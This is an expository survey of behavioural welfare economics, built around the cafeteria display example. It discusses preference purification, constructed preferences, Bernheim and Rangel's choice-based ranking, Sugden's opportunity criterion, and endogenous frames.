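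The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made the cafeteria example famous, argued that the director cannot just give customers what they would choose for themselves, because their choices depend on where she puts the food. They concluded that she should pick the arrangement she thinks will leave customers best off. But they also wanted such decisions to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The director can meet this standard only if Joe has a view about cake and fruit that does not change with the display.

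### The search for a hidden preference

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many behavioural economists look for such a view by treating choices that vary with the context as mistakes and asking what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. These economists then use the answer as the standard of welfare. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They count Salant and Rubinstein's work on frames as an example, and regard Bernheim and Rangel's ranking rule as similar because it excludes suspect choices.

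A mistake is easy to identify when the options differ only in price, as when a customer picks the more expensive of two companies that supply the same electricity. Cake and fruit can be ranked only by Joe's own view of them. The same problem arises in a coffee mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

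### A flawless reasoner at the counter

To test the method, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information. In all other respects he is just like Joe. If purification works, his choice between cake and fruit should be the same wherever they are on the counter. Infante and colleagues argue that it may not be:

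1. The position of the food is no reason to value it more or less.
2. SuperReasoner knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. His reasons may still not determine how much enjoyment is worth a given loss of health.
3. If they don't, he cannot conclude that either food is better, or that the two are equally good.
4. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and acting on it breaks no rule of sound reasoning.

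If even a flawless reasoner can be swayed by the display, Joe's choices need not be mistakes. Even if a perfectly rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking where his reasons did not settle the choice. Joe has not invented one, so the director could not discover it by studying him.

The argument depends on its second step, which is a supposition. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning must always settle such trade-offs, but they do not prove that it fails to settle this one. They do show that the director cannot infer a mistake from the effect of the display alone. She would need other evidence, for example that Joe is allergic to nuts and did not realise the cake contained them.

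A real reasoner faced a similar problem in the 1950s. The statistician Leonard Savage considered four gambles, each decided by drawing one of 100 tickets:

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences violate expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their prizes, weighted by probability. In each choice, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and on the other tickets the two choices are identical. Savage then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected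 an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that Savage had discovered what he preferred all along. His extra question gave him one more inclination, which he decided to trust. Someone who began with the same inclinations could have resolved the conflict the other way.

Infante and colleagues make the same objection to Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's statistical version of purification, which a doctor might use to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The method takes the patient's earlier answers to questions about risk and corrects for any tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. But people who make Savage's original choices have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly, so it is hard to say what mistake they made. Infante and colleagues accept the method as a way for the doctor to resolve inconsistencies in the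 patient's answers, provided nobody claims that the result was hidden in the patient's mind.

### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that an observer can sometimes tell what Joe really prefers. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets eating sugar, then these things matter more to him than sweets, and he prefers fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks life should have room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he were in the cafeteria and did not have enough money for cake, he would regret having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these attitudes represents his true self would not help, because his answer could also depend on where he was when asked.

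This answer works for the Joe they describe. If Joe instead regretted the cake even while standing at the counter, the director would have better evidence that he preferred fruit. Hausman's approach can therefore succeed in some cases, but the director would have to check that the regret did not also depend on the context.

Infante and colleagues also argue that the idea of error adds nothing to the psychology. Joe takes the cake or the fruit depending on which one the display draws his attention to, so psychologists can explain both choices without calling either correct. That is true, but they could also explain why a shopper overlooks a sales tax without using the word "error", and the shopper would still be wrong about the price. An analyst can identify an error from the facts about the options even when the psychological explanation does not need the concept.

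### Preferences that people construct

Joe may have no preference between cake and fruit until he has to choose. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic hold that preferences are often "constructed in the process of elicitation". Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, finds this more convincing than the idea of a hidden ranking. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how well off they are. They combine these feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weight they give to each can depend on the context. Someone who always takes apples over pears may only be following a rule adopted to save thought.

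According to Bernheim, standard welfare economics assumes that people are the best judges of their own well-being, that a coherent and stable ranking governs their judgements, and that this ranking guides their choices. Bernheim rejects the stable ranking but thinks welfare economics can do without it. In his view, people still choose with the aim of benefiting themselves, and they remain the best judges of what they want for its own sake. He calls these judgements *direct*. *Indirect* judgements are about the means to what a person wants, and they can be wrong, as when Joe mistakenly thinks a cake contains no nuts.

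The director should therefore disregard choices based on a misunderstanding and accept the others, even when they conflict. If Joe understands both foods, neither of his choices is a mistake, and P\* leaves cake and fruit unranked.

Bernheim thus accepts much of the critique, but has to explain why choices matter if they don't reveal an underlying preference. People also construct an answer when a survey asks how happy they are, and an analyst could rely on that instead. Bernheim replies that a policymaker has to select an option for someone, and that people weigh their concerns for the same purpose when they select for themselves. People answer a survey for a different purpose, and their answers depend on how they understand the words. At a party, Norma says that wine would make her happier than a soft drink, but she takes the soft drink because she has to drive home. If she takes "happier"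 to mean happier at the party, her answer leaves out her concern about driving.

This is a good reason to respect a choice that someone has thought about, but a weaker reason to respect one made by habit, since a person following a rule may not be weighing anything at the time.

### Deferring to people without a complete ranking

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can still defer to people's own views of their interests. Thoma argues that the idea of a hidden ranking is problematic on either of two readings. If the ranking is really in Joe's mind, then he acts against his own better judgement whenever he departs from it. People sometimes do this, but it is implausible as an explanation of every framing effect. If it is only the ranking Joe would have under ideal conditions, it may not reflect what he wants now.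 Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that does not make reading worthless to them while they are still ignorant.

Thoma's solution is to start from the desires that people use to form preferences, such as wanting food that is tasty, healthy and cheap. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standards. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, the other snacks presumably satisfy their desires better. If their choice between two snacks changes with the display, either their desires do not determine which is better or the analyst lacks the evidence to tell which. P\* ranks the liquorice below the other snacks and leaves the two snacks unranked, which is what Thoma thinks an opponent of paternalism should want.

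Thoma concludes that the critique defeats the search for a complete hidden ranking but not Bernheim and Rangel's method. The link between consistent choices and desires is only a presumption, though, and it fails, for example, for the supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle. The method also allows an analyst to overrule people's mistakes about how to get what they want. Thoma acknowledges that some opponents of paternalism may object to this too. If they defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it is not obvious why they should overrule people who are wrong about how to get it.

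In *The precision fallacy* (2026), Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. Even so, nothing may determine which preferences they should have. Take someone who cares about three features of a flat:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

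If this person picks whichever flat is better on more features, they prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. Because these preferences form a cycle, an estate agent who charged for every switch could keep taking their money, which gives them a good reason to settle on a ranking. But reversing any one of the three preferences would end the cycle, and each reversal puts a different flat first. Until the person decides, an economist who says that one flat is really best for them is adding the economist's own judgment.

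Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how preferences fit together. This avoids the claim that a perfectly rational agent exists inside each person, but not Thoma's problem, because the three consistent rankings of the flats fit together equally well. According to Thoma, Beck allows further reasons, such as health, to help decide between consistent rankings. Thoma replies that an economist who uses them is no longer only deferring to the person. An economist who favours fruit because it is healthy should say so, and the decision should be subject to democratic control.

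### Judging by opportunity

Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the critique, proposes to stop ranking the options. As Thoma describes it, his *opportunity criterion* counts a change as an improvement for someone if it adds to their options without taking any away. If the cafeteria adds soup to a menu of cake and fruit, Joe is better off, whatever he then eats. If it removes the cake, he is worse off. If it replaces the cake with soup, the criterion does not determine whether he is better or worse off.

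Sugden regards Joe as responsible for all his choices, including those that conflict, so economists don't have to decide which are really his. The criterion is also meant for citizens, not a benevolent planner. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices depend on context may still want public officials to respect those choices.

The drawback is that the director cannot use the criterion to decide what to put at the front. Both displays offer cake and fruit, so neither gives Joe more opportunity. Nor can an employer use it to decide whether to enrol workers automatically, as long as workers can choose any contribution rate under both defaults.

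P\* does not rank cake against fruit either, but Bernheim and Rangel's method can support a ranking when a display misleads people. In one of Thoma's examples, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie, not knowing that it is sweet and contains no meat. Suppose they would take it if it had a label. An analyst can then disregard the uninformed choice and rank the pie above the snack they took, which is a reason to add the label. Counting the options gives no such reason, because the pie is available with or without the label.

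Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, add that the criterion does not cover people who acknowledge that they have lost control, such as some drug addicts, and that it gives no clear way to distinguish a baker who puts the nicest cakes in the window from a supermarket that uses scent to change its customers' moods.

### Values that come into conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev trace these disagreements to three values that economists could hold together as long as choices did not depend on context:

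- *Normative individualism*: one option can be better for a person than another only if they choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if they choose it in every context.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for a person is the same in every context.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, what the person chooses is better for them.

If Joe always took the fruit, all three values would imply that fruit is better for him. But he takes cake under one display and fruit under the other. Consumer sovereignty then implies that cake is better for him under the first display and fruit under the second, while normative context-independence implies that the display makes no difference. An economist has to give up one of these values or say nothing about this choice.

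| Approach | Individualism | Context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering people towards purified preferences | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | Keeps | Rejects | Keeps |
| Measuring pleasure and pain | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects |
| Bernheim and Rangel's method | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Bernheim and Rangel's method keeps everything only when choices do not conflict. Individualism, the weakest of the three values and the one that Lecouteux and Mitrouchev recommend as a basis, still excludes some models. One is the model in Rubinstein and Salant's example of an option that is always chosen despite being worse. That model ranks a above b although the person never chooses a over b.

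To go further, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest treating a person's contexts as voters and borrowing from the theory of collective decisions. P\* would then be a unanimity rule. Other rules, such as majority rule, could rank cake against fruit. But a majority rule would need a reason to count some contexts and not others, because the director could change the result by adding displays with cake at the front.

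### Choices that people would make again

Another way to resolve a conflict is to ask the chooser. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira imagines Norah, who orders an apple a week ahead but takes a chocolate bar when both are in front of her, as many employees did in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment. Ferreira compares three rules for deciding which of Norah's choices count.

| Choices that count | What is better for Norah |
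|---|---|
| Those that stay the same in every context | No answer |
| Those that follow careful reasoning | The apple, if she chose the chocolate on impulse |
| Those she would now want to repeat | The chocolate, if that is the only choice she would repeat |

Ferreira favours the rule based on what people would want to repeat, and gives examples in which the other rules seem to fail. If Norah becomes a vegetarian after years of eating pork, her choices conflict, but the old ones no longer matter to her. She might also think carefully before buying basic travel insurance and still wish later she had paid for better cover. Conversely, she may be happy to repeat a choice she made out of habit.

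People often expect to make a different choice from the one they would want themselves to make. Ferreira cites a survey in which Benjamin and colleagues asked 929 people about both, using imaginary choices such as whether to take a job with more sleep or one with more pay. The two answers differed in 28 per cent of cases.

The rule has the same problem as the case of Joe and the mirror, since Norah may endorse the chocolate when she is hungry and the apple after lunch. Ferreira accepts that such answers can be unreliable and applies them only to Norah's welfare at the time she gives them. This limits the claim, but an analyst who asked her an hour later might still have to reverse the ranking.

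Ferreira's rule is more cautious when someone disowns a choice that they have made every time. For example, just over half of smokers in Great Britain say they want to quit. The rule stops the analyst from concluding that smoking is better for these smokers, but it doesn't justify concluding that quitting is better.

### When people shape their own frames

Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, give a reason to distrust even choices that never vary. In their model, what people do can change the frame in which they next choose. One of their examples treats a smoker's health as the frame:

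| | Good health | Poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | −1 |
| Smokes | 2 | 0 |

In either state of health, smoking is worth 1 more than not smoking. Someone who takes their health as given therefore always smokes, and P\* ranks smoking higher. But smoking leads to poor health, so in the long run the smoker gets 0, while a nonsmoker stays healthy and gets 1. Anyone who took this into account would rank not smoking higher.

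Bernheim and Rangel can reply that health is not a frame by their test, because it would still matter if a planner made the decision. An analyst could also drop the choices of a smoker who thinks smoking will not affect their health, because that smoker misunderstands the consequences.

Aspirations fit the idea of a frame better. In another of Dalton and Ghosal's examples, a person with low aspirations gets a payoff of 1 from leaving their life as it is and 0 from trying to change it. With high aspirations, they get 0 from leaving it as it is and 2 from trying to change it. Each choice also produces the aspirations that make it the better choice, so someone who starts with low aspirations can keep getting 1 indefinitely. P\* does not rank the two choices, although change is better in the long run.

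A policy that raised this person's aspirations once could have a lasting effect, because they would then choose to change and their aspirations would stay high. Improving the smoker's health once would achieve nothing lasting, because they would go on smoking. Dalton and Ghosal suggest helping such people to foresee the effects of what they do. If the smoker takes the effect on health into account with probability π, not smoking is better by 1 with that probability and worse by 1 otherwise. Its average advantage is

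π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1,

so the smoker will stop if π is above one half. Dalton and Ghosal acknowledge that an analyst cannot learn from choices alone how actions change frames, and suggest looking for evidence in psychology and neuroscience.
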